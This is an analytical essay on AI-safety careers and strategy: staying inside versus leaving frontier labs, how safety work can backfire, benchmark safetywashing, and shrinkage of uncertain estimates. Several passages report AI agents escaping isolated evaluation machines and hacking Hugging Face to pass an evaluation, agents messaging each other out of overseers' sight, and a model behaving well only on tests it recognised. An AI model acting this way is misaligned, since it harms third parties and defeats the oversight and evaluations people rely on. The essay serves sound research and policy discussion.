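The people involved still disagree about what went wrong. In 2024 Toner said that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that companies can't be trusted to govern themselves under pressure to make profits. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI blamed a breakdown in trust, not worries about the safety of its products, and found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

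A different board might have won. The directors gave employees and investors very little explanation, so few people had a reason to take their side. A board that had published its evidence and had a respected successor ready might have kept more of the staff. If so, the directors had real power and used it badly. But Microsoft and the employees might have brought Altman back whatever the board said, in which case the directors had little real power. We can't tell which explanation is right from this one case, because it fits both.

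Boards meet in private, so outsiders can't easily tell what Karnofsky achieved in his four years on OpenAI's board. He may have persuaded the company to take a precaution it would otherwise have skipped, or he may have had no effect. The grant could have been worthwhile even though the most visible use of the board's power failed. Anyone considering a similar seat should still ask who could reverse the board's decisions, and how quickly.

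### The case for staying inside

Most people who want influence over an AI company join its staff. Companies that build the most advanced models give their researchers early access to those models and a chance to persuade the people who decide how the models are used. Someone already working there also needs no further preparation, which is a big advantage if the decisive choices are a year away.

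In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky gave a reason why the timing could matter so much. He described a period when AI systems are roughly as capable as people but not yet far beyond them. Even a few months of such systems could provide millions of person-years of work on alignment and other safety problems, but somebody would have to assign them to those problems instead of to making more powerful AI. Employees would be much better placed to argue for this than outsiders, who might not even know that the period had begun.

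He also doubts that resigning would slow the race much. If everyone who shares his worries avoided AI companies, he expects progress would slow slightly, but people who care less about the risks would get most of the investment and many of the jobs. He would welcome the delay but thinks the overall result would be bad. Everyone would be better off if people like oneself stopped littering, but on this view the same isn't true of racing, because too many of the other companies *want* to race.

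That description was more convincing in July 2025 than it is now. Bengio (2026) says that when the UN Security Council met to discuss AI in autumn 2026, Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his own call for a slowdown. Speeches are easy to give, and both companies have continued to develop more powerful models. But if the leaders of two of the biggest companies really would prefer to slow down, the race looks more like the coordination problem that Karnofsky said it wasn't, and pressure for an agreement has a better chance of working.

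In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it. According to one reader's summary of the post, he thought this might be his best way to improve AI safety, although he saw substantial risks of catastrophe and supported restraint in building more capable AI. The job fits the advice to choose work that is useful from the first day, because his ideas could improve how Claude behaves even if he never rises to a more senior post.

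Employees can also press for change together. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), more than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission, which Nolan describes as partly a response to such concerns. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, so the pressure had limits. The incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, would also have given the companies a reason to pause even without the letter.

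### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation post, in which he accuses both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

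The post reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days. They add that calls for a slowdown from the companies' own chief executives increased it further, so Coxon deserves only part of the credit. Even so, few researchers will ever reach that many people through their research.

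People listened to Coxon because he had worked at both companies, so his position did give him influence. But he used that influence by resigning, which he can do only once. We shouldn't expect the next resignation to have the same effect. If 50 more researchers published similar warnings one after another, the last would probably get a short paragraph in the technology news. A large group leaving together might attract much more attention and make it harder for the company to train its next model.

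Coxon's decision to leave is easier to defend than some other departures because he did research on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns most of its general abilities. By leaving, he stopped helping to make AI more powerful. A safety researcher who leaves also takes away whatever protection they were providing. How much protection is lost depends partly on whether the company would have done the same work without them.

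David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is more troubling for people who stay in the hope of gaining influence. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he worked on the safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years. In an essay for *The Atlantic* in October, Robinson wrote that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that fixing problems after they appear "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

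By his own account, Robinson was one of the longest-serving people at the company. He had the experience and access that someone planning a career there would hope for, but he still concluded that the culture was broken. Writing the safety report for a launch evidently didn't let him decide when to launch. But the reports may have led OpenAI to disclose more than it otherwise would have, so his years there could have been useful even if he never changed its pace.

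Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that nobody will find the political will to restrain AI while only the companies can see how fast it is advancing. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Independent checks could change this, but the people doing them need to understand how the companies work, which Benton had learnt at Anthropic. Leaving also doesn't have to mean losing access, since in November METR became one of the organisations evaluating OpenAI's safeguards from inside.

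On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called on everyone who prioritises safety to leave the frontier companies. He accepts there are "real reasons to continue" working there, including much better information and resources than the public has. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, partly because safety work sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says he spent years believing whatever let him carry on with work he loved, and suspects some readers are doing the same.

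Bengio wants researchers to join efforts such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and he says it lacks time and people. He therefore has an interest in persuading researchers to leave, just as Karnofsky has an interest in persuading them that Anthropic is a good place to work. These interests don't show that either man's argument is wrong.

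Karnofsky and Bengio disagree less than they seem to. Departures could hardly slow the race, as Karnofsky argues, and many of the people who leave could still do more good elsewhere, as Bengio argues. For an individual, the choice depends on whether their work at the company reduces risk more than the best job they could get outside it. An engineer who builds monitoring tools for a model that millions of people use may have nothing comparable to do at LawZero, while a theorist who doesn't need access to the latest models may give up very little by moving.

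### What the people who stayed said

Two senior people at Anthropic answered Coxon in public, and both agreed with much of what he said. Nolan quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He thought companies continue because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors will win.

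These replies suggest that insiders can speak honestly without resigning, at least at Anthropic and when they are as senior as these two. They also support some of Coxon's case. If the people in charge of alignment at the most safety-minded company are this worried and the company continues anyway, their influence must be limited. Hubinger and Marks might answer that the company would behave worse without them. That could easily be true, but someone could say the same at almost any level of risk, so it can't be the only reason to stay.

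Coxon described a different problem to *Time*, in a passage that Bengio quotes. He said many of his colleagues had become resigned to the race and had decided to keep their heads down and make their own part as safe as they could. Such people still want AI to go well, but they have stopped trying to change the decisions that worry them most, which was their reason for being there.

Money makes it harder to notice such a change in oneself. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or watch its shares fall, but admitted that some risk of distorted incentives would remain. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would take equity at all, arguing that someone whose job is to judge a model's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding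 that further training or release is unsafe. This seems right as a general rule. If an employee holds $5 million of shares and a warning would cut the share price by a fifth, giving it would cost them $1 million.

Nearly all of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from an unusual group of people. Researchers who resign in protest write essays about it, but those who quietly persuaded a manager to delay a launch may not be free to say so, and those whose aims have drifted may not realise it. Counting public resignations therefore can't show how often staying works. A company could help by recording when safety staff objected to a decision and what happened next, then letting an outside evaluator publish the totals.

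Someone about to take such a job can do a small version of this on their own. They could write down which decisions they hope to influence within a year and what the company would have to do to make them leave, then give the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI.

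## Whether safety work causes harm that offsets its benefits

Some people in AI safety worry that their work could *backfire*, meaning that its indirect effects could increase the risk it aimed to reduce, which would be worse than having no effect. Safety research might make AI more capable, or remove a company's reason to delay a release. It might replace precautions that companies would have taken anyway, or make a dangerous system look safe. Campaigns for regulation might provoke a bigger campaign against it. Possibilities like these help to explain odds as close to even as Karnofsky's, but we can check several of them against evidence.

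### Training models on people's ratings

*Capabilities externalities* occur when work meant for safety speeds up AI progress. The usual example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, did much of the early work on RLHF because they wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula.

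The method also made models much easier to sell. In tests that OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method. Its success drew enormous investment into AI and pushed rivals to release their own chatbots. People still disagree about how long the industry would have taken to reach this point without the safety researchers.

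Even without safety researchers, companies would probably have trained chatbots on people's ratings before long, since they had collected such ratings for years to improve search, translation and advertising. People also tend to prefer clever answers. *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models and found a 79% correlation between general ability and scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model's conversation suits human preferences. A company that wants a more capable assistant therefore has reasons other than safety to train on preferences.

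Suppose RLHF brought powerful AI forward by six months, and each extra year of preparation would have cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. Losing those six months would then have raised the risk by one percentage point. If RLHF reduced the risk by more than that, perhaps by teaching models to refuse to help with weapons, it would still have been beneficial on balance. But it would be inconsistent to credit the researchers with all the benefits of RLHF because they developed it first, while excusing the harm because someone else would have developed it anyway.

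Christiano has defended the work on RLHF. According to Wei Dai's summary in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he argues that researchers have to solve some easier problems, such as aligning current models, before they can align much more capable ones, and that RLHF gave them knowledge and skills for the harder job. This is plausible, but it could justify almost any work on current models, so it needs an account of which skills carry over.

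A commenter on Dai's post complained that RLHF makes hidden problems worse. Ren and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. More capable chat models flattered users more, but base models, which haven't been trained to act as chat assistants, showed almost the same trend, so RLHF can't be the whole cause. However, when models judged how likely they were to be right, chat models' average error was about 11.5% higher than base models'.

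### The founding of three AI companies

People worried about AI also helped start the companies that build it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In 2010, he and his co-founder Demis Hassabis had spoken at a conference run by the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organization that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped found. Through that circle they met Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute, who became one of DeepMind's first investors.

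Altman's writing connects the same worries to OpenAI. In early 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject. A few months later he wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI is AI with general human-level ability). He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about one of his harshest critics, but his account is consistent with the earlier evidence.

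Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up a company that presented itself from the start as focused on safety. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had long funded work on extinction risk, led its first large investment round in 2021. Anthropic says it had a version of Claude in 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic is now one of the leading AI developers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes METR researcher Daniel Filan's comparison with oil. If people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, Filan said, one might think something was going wrong.

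How AI would have developed without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic is a matter of judgement. Legg and Hassabis already wanted to build general AI, but few investors would fund this in 2010, so DeepMind might have started later or not at all. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition came from a university group in Toronto, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Neither depended on the safety movement. Google also had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT but held it back. Without OpenAI, the race to release such products would probably have started later, perhaps by one to three years, and Google would probably have led it. Anthropic's effect is harder to guess, because several of its founders had been building large models at OpenAI and might have stayed there.

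The best defence is that people who care less about the risks would have taken their place, which is much like Karnofsky's argument for working at AI companies. The safety frameworks are some evidence that these replacements would have been worse. But if one to three more years of preparation would have been valuable, the frameworks would have to do a lot of good to offset the lost time. Most of this harm came from telling ambitious people how powerful AI would be, and from funding them, so it is a stronger warning for people who do those things than for someone designing a test for deception.

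### Solving the problems leaders can see

Dai argues that safety research can do harm even if it makes no model more capable. Dai calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and governments can see and understand it. They are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while such a problem remains open. Solving it therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for *illegible* problems, which leaders overlook or don't understand. Dai's examples in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* include the concentration of power that advanced AI might bring, and the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy before we rely on them for safety research.

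Suppose the visible problems will take six years to solve, the hidden ones will take eight, and leaders will release powerful AI as soon as the visible ones are solved. The hidden problems then threaten us for two years. If extra researchers solve the visible problems in four years, the danger lasts four years instead of two. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may have negative expected value, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

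Many commenters replied that leaders don't wait. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the release will happen in year three regardless, solving a visible problem by then removes a danger without bringing the release forward.

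Let $p$ be the chance that leaders would wait for a solution. If they would, solving the problem early costs $C$ in lost preparation. If they wouldn't, it brings a benefit $B$. The work then does more harm than good when

$$pC > (1-p)B.$$

With a 20% chance of waiting, the lost preparation has to matter more than four times as much as the problem itself.

Leaders have shown more willingness to wait since Dai wrote in November 2025. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some research was slowly resuming under new safeguards by late August. This resembles the sequence Dai describes, in which a visible problem causes a delay that ends once there is progress on the problem.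 But OpenAI began its next big training run two days after publishing that post, so its leaders weren't waiting for every visible problem to be solved.

The claim that leaders don't wait also weakens Dai's alternative. If leaders ignore problems they can see, showing them a hidden one won't stop them. Revealing it might still attract researchers and money, since Dai expects hidden problems to be neglected. That is a good reason to work on hidden problems whatever leaders do.

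One reader said the argument made them care slightly less about protecting people from AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats. This seems like the wrong work to give up, because a filter that stops a terrorist from getting help with a pathogen protects people even if a philosophical problem remains unsolved. This is roughly what people mean when they answer the argument with "good things are good."

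### Outside work that replaces company work

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2026 describes how safety work might change very little, even if it succeeds. AI companies spend on safety only until it stops being worth the money to them. If a charity pays for a tool that a company would have built a few months later, the company saves the expense and ends up about as safe as before. If outsiders add $20 million of safety work and companies respond by cutting $15 million of their own, the world gains only $5 million of it, and the companies have $15 million more to spend on something else, such as building more powerful AI.

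Safety work may reduce the worry that motivates it. AI incidents worry companies, governments and voters, who then demand more safety. Better safety means fewer incidents, so people worry less and put less effort into safety. Similarly, lighting a fire in a room with a thermostat mostly causes the heating to switch off. On this view, a researcher who prevents a small accident may also prevent the new law that would have followed it.

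The post exempts work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as ambitious alignment research and methods for checking whether countries comply with a treaty. It recommends political advocacy, so that somebody has a plan ready when an incident occurs. It applies the argument about lost warnings only until AI systems can take over, because a serious failure after that would leave nobody to learn from it.

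The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test case. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack, using computers that should have been cut off from the internet. The models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, largely to find ways to pass the evaluation.

Smaller warnings had changed very little. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving one another messages on a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the board. METR had also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hardly anyone acted on these warnings, so little would have been lost by preventing the incidents.

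Preventing the break-in would have cost more. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but wasn't running them on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Fairly ordinary safety work could have prevented both the attack and the reaction to it.

### What companies and lawmakers did next

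OpenAI paused some training and moved staff to security and alignment. It now requires monitoring the reasoning of any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and evaluation that uses tools. According to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), its investigation used 3 million hours of chip time, which outside experts valued at $4–15 million. The delays to its research probably cost far more. OpenAI says it was also preparing for Astra's hacking ability, so the break-in only partly explains these measures.

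The response supports the claim that companies pay for safety when failures become expensive. It is weaker evidence that they would replace all the work outsiders do. METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of why the agents misbehaved, and a company's own report would not be independent however much it spent.

Lawmakers reacted quickly. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, a House Democrat and a House Republican proposed security standards for AI agents, and *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) linked their proposal to the breach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI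 companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, though their draft would also have overridden state laws.

The break-in was not the only reason for these proposals. People close to talks on a bipartisan Senate bill said the main motive for it was Coxon's resignation from Anthropic (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The excitement also faded, and bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked a different safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

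Interest had revived by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals in Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. The White House had also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The three bills were much stronger than earlier ones, but none had become law more than four months after the break-in, so a warning seems to raise the chance of a law, but not enough to make one likely.

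### Whether to hope for incidents

The forum post says that more warnings of this kind would be great. But neither Hugging Face nor the people whose private data the agents obtained agreed to take part in a demonstration. The post doesn't tell anyone to cause an incident, and a donor who funds treaty research instead of a monitoring tool isn't sabotaging anything. But an engineer who sees how to prevent a break-in and keeps quiet, hoping it will frighten politicians, is using other people's losses to win an argument.

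There are practical problems too. Suppose a serious incident has a 10% chance of leading to a law that cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. The expected political benefit is a 0.2-point reduction in that risk. If the incident has more than a 1-in-500 chance of becoming a catastrophe, it does more harm than good, even without counting any lesser damage. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, and it will rise as models become more capable. Lawmakers may also respond with a bad law, and companies would have good reason to shut out safety researchers they suspected of hoping for an accident.

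We can get many of the warnings without the damage. METR wants companies to log misbehaviour by their agents and have the worst cases investigated, ideally by independent researchers. If OpenAI had published what its team saw in May, fewer senators would have paid attention than after a break-in, but outsiders could have asked about its safeguards six weeks earlier.

### Scores that make AI look safe

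Safety research can also do harm by reassuring people too much. Ren and colleagues tested how easily this might happen. They gave each model one score for general ability, based on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and then checked how closely its results on safety benchmarks followed that score. These are some of the results for chat models:

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with general ability |
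|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Suiting human preferences in conversation | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Resisting automated attempts to get harmful answers | −42.8% |
| Not flattering the user | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

On all of these benchmarks, a higher score means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. Tests of general ability have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, which makes the first three benchmarks look much like additional tests of ability. About half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a bigger model, then present the higher scores as progress on safety.

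A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, even if it improved only by becoming more capable, but this doesn't show that it is safer overall. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help someone design a weapon. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a badly designed test may measure nothing.

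Later work on AI agents suggests a looser connection between capability and safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that the two improve only partly together, and that safety training reduced vulnerability more than greater capability alone would predict. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) similarly attributes changes in safety between versions of a model largely to alignment methods and specialised training. However, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own.

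How strongly a safety benchmark correlates with general capability can depend heavily on how it is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what agents did and pick out the unsafe ones. R-Judge scores correlated at 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test when they counted both missed dangers and false alarms, but at only 0.16 when they counted false alarms alone. On the official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. Wang and colleagues also found a strong trade-off between two benchmarks across seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18. Ren and colleagues' largest correlations, across 26 models, are too strong to dismiss on these grounds, but their moderate ones deserve some caution.

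Scores can mislead people, and in a few cases they probably did. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting a high score on one part of a bias test as evidence of safety, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean record on tests it could recognise is another case. In the clearest example of false assurance, OpenAI ran agents with fewer safeguards than its customers' models have, on isolated computers that had passed a safety check, and the agents later escaped from them.

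### Opposition and polarisation

Campaigns for AI regulation have met well-funded opposition. According to Transformer, by spring 2026 Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, so it was reacting at least partly to safety legislation. But industries usually fight rules that cost them money. Advocates could avoid this opposition only by not asking for such rules, and then they wouldn't get the rules either.

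Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a popular movement would drop extinction risk in favour of causes that draw a bigger crowd, such as stopping data centres. He also fears that a badly run movement would waste both the field's credibility with experts and the public's broad but vague support for regulation. Other advocates answer that extinction already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so they may need allies to get it onto the agenda at all.

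In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written about extinction risk and posted 34 messages on the chat server of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. The attack is a serious warning that talk of extinction may lead some people to violence, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often. Transformer observes that decades of alarming messages about the climate haven't led to the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

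There is little sign so far that advocacy has split the United States neatly by party. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing together for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later, at a hearing that Hawley chaired, senators disagreed over whether slowing down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). These events don't show what effect advocacy had. Measuring that would require comparing opinion before and after a campaign, preferably also against opinion in places that had no campaign.

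### Which harms have happened

The best-documented harm is that safety work sped up AI development. Safety advocates helped start leading AI companies, and safety researchers developed a method that made chatbots commercially successful. We don't know by how many months or years this sped up AI, or whether the benefits made up for it. Misleading safety scores and organised opposition are also well documented, but there is little evidence that they made a catastrophe more likely.

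Dai's argument is plausible, and OpenAI's pause fits it, but nobody has shown that a hidden problem went unsolved because researchers fixed a visible one. It is also plausible that outside work replaces company work, and companies could help test this by publishing what they spent on a safeguard before and after a charity released a similar one. Lost warnings are the hardest to document, because nobody can observe the political response to an incident that didn't happen.

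Considering only direct effects would not have prevented the documented harms. RLHF had a promising direct effect and would have easily passed MathiasKB's test, yet much of its influence came through investors and rivals who saw its commercial success. A researcher with a new safety method should therefore ask whether an AI company would want it even if it did nothing for safety. If so, the company may well develop it anyway, and the researcher could mainly be helping it do so sooner.

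## Ways to weigh the two under uncertainty

Suppose a funder can spend a million dollars on a test that detects deception in AI models, a course for new researchers, or a campaign for a new law. The funder has an estimate of how much each would reduce the risk from AI, but some estimates are more reliable than others. The estimate for the test might come from trials on several models, while the estimate for the course comes from a series of guesses about people's careers. A funder who simply picks the option with the highest estimate is trusting the guesses as much as the trials.

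### Shrinking a rough estimate

Karnofsky explained how to correct for this in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). One of his examples compares a new restaurant, with three online reviews averaging five stars, to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most of us would trust the older restaurant's score more. The beer-ranking site BeerAdvocate deals with such cases by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. By that formula, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

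The imaginary reviews are a form of *shrinkage*, which pulls an estimate towards what one expected beforehand, and pulls harder on less reliable estimates. Suppose the true effects of safety projects follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\tau$, so that $\tau$ measures how widely projects really differ. If an estimate $x$ has an error with standard deviation $s$, the best guess at the true effect is

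$$x\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

(Amodei worked out the mathematics for GiveWell, long before Anthropic existed.)

When $\tau = 1$, the best guess for a project with an estimated direct effect of 2 and an error of 1 is 1. For a project with an estimated indirect effect of 10 and an error of 5, the best guess is 10/26, or 0.38. So although the indirect project's estimated effect is five times as large, its best guess is less than half as large.

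But indirect effects may vary more than direct ones, because a few courses or campaigns have very large effects while most have almost none. With $\tau = 5$ for indirect effects, the estimate of 10 shrinks only to 5, and the indirect project is clearly better. The two projects are equally good when $\tau$ for indirect effects is about 1.7, or, if direct effects vary just as widely, when $\tau$ for both is about 2.2.

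So two funders can agree on both estimates and both errors and still choose different projects if they disagree about how much indirect effects vary. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, thought a similar disagreement had arisen in global health, where GiveWell and another charity adviser, Giving What We Can, differed mainly over how widely charities vary in cost-effectiveness. He started from a published figure of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity would then spend about $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they differed by a factor of ten.

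The result also depends on the prior mean. Karnofsky had sceptical expectations for charity, and a mean of zero reflects scepticism about field-building. Someone who believes the average course is worth 2 units should shrink the estimate of 10 towards 2, which gives 2.3 when $\tau = 1$. That beats the direct project, but the estimate adds only about 0.3 to what this person already believed the average course was worth.

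Many people allow for uncertainty more casually, by dividing a speculative estimate by ten. Karnofsky objects that such a discount may not match the size of the error. In the example above, the right multiplier for the indirect estimate is about 0.04 if $\tau = 1$ and 0.5 if $\tau = 5$, so dividing by ten leaves the estimate too high in the first case and too low in the second.

Karnofsky also concluded, more surprisingly, that the more someone promises on the same sort of evidence, the less we should expect. If the error is as large as the estimate itself, then with $\tau = 1$ an estimate of $X$ shrinks to $X/(X^2+1)$. A claimed effect of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and a claimed effect of 100 to only 0.01. This would weaken the case for taking a job mainly because it might one day let you save the world.

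The conclusion depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution, under which an effect 100 times the usual spread is practically impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, accepted the need to adjust estimates but replied that the right distribution is often quite different. Suppose one project in 1,000 is worth 100 units and the rest are worth nothing. An evaluator approves all the good projects, but also wrongly approves one in 100 of the others. An approved project then has about a 9% chance of being good, so it is worth about 9 units on average, even though most approved projects are worth nothing. The value of field-building may well be distributed more like this, if a few programmes like MATS account for most of the benefit.

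### Why the best-looking project disappoints

Comparing many options makes the problem worse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. An option often comes top partly because somebody overestimated it. In their simplest illustration, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so the person choosing should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

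This favours indirect work if its estimates are noisier. If we add three indirect projects that are also worth zero, but whose estimates have an error of five, the best-looking one will seem worth 4.2 on average, and one of the three will rank first among all six projects about four times in five. A funder could spend years supporting the indirect projects that look best, even though none of them is better than the direct ones it rejected.

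The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ widely, because an outstanding option can rank first without a lucky estimate. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper fixed some figures for this effect that were wrong because of a simulation error, but the pattern stayed the same. They recommend shrinking every estimate before choosing, which removes the disappointment on average if the assumptions about the true effects are right.

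A funder might hope to learn $\tau$ from its own records. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did an article published a year later, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. A hierarchical model uses the spread of the estimates to infer the spread of the true effects. If the estimates for a set of courses vary much more than their errors would explain, the courses' true effects probably differ.

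Estimating $\tau$ this way takes a lot of courses. With an error of 5, the estimates will have a standard deviation of 5.1 if $\tau$ is 1 and 5.4 if $\tau$ is 2. Those two values of $\tau$ are on opposite sides of the point where the indirect project becomes better, but a funder would need estimates for more than 600 courses to tell them apart with much confidence. If better evaluation reduced the error to 2, about 40 would be enough. The field doesn't have 600 courses, but it could pool several years of cohorts from the ones it has. Following up rejected applicants would therefore help funders judge both the programme in question and how sceptical to be about the next one.

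Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) is more skeptical of such corrections. In a summary of the essay, its author calls the Bayesian remedies "often unrealistic" where people understand the uncertainty poorly, and considers it a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities. That seems right about the exact figures, since nobody knows whether a course's error is 5 or 8. But the formula can still show what a disagreement is about, and a funder who refuses to shrink any estimate is also assuming that $\tau$ is enormous.

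### How well researchers judge direct work

The example gave the direct estimate an error of 1, which made it fairly reliable. The best evidence on whether that is realistic comes from TASTE, in which researchers chose between AI safety proposals. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5.

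Before the researchers discussed their scores in pairs, they agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. After the discussions, they agreed on 49% of all comparisons. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 comparisons, out of 353, where a researcher reported strong confidence.

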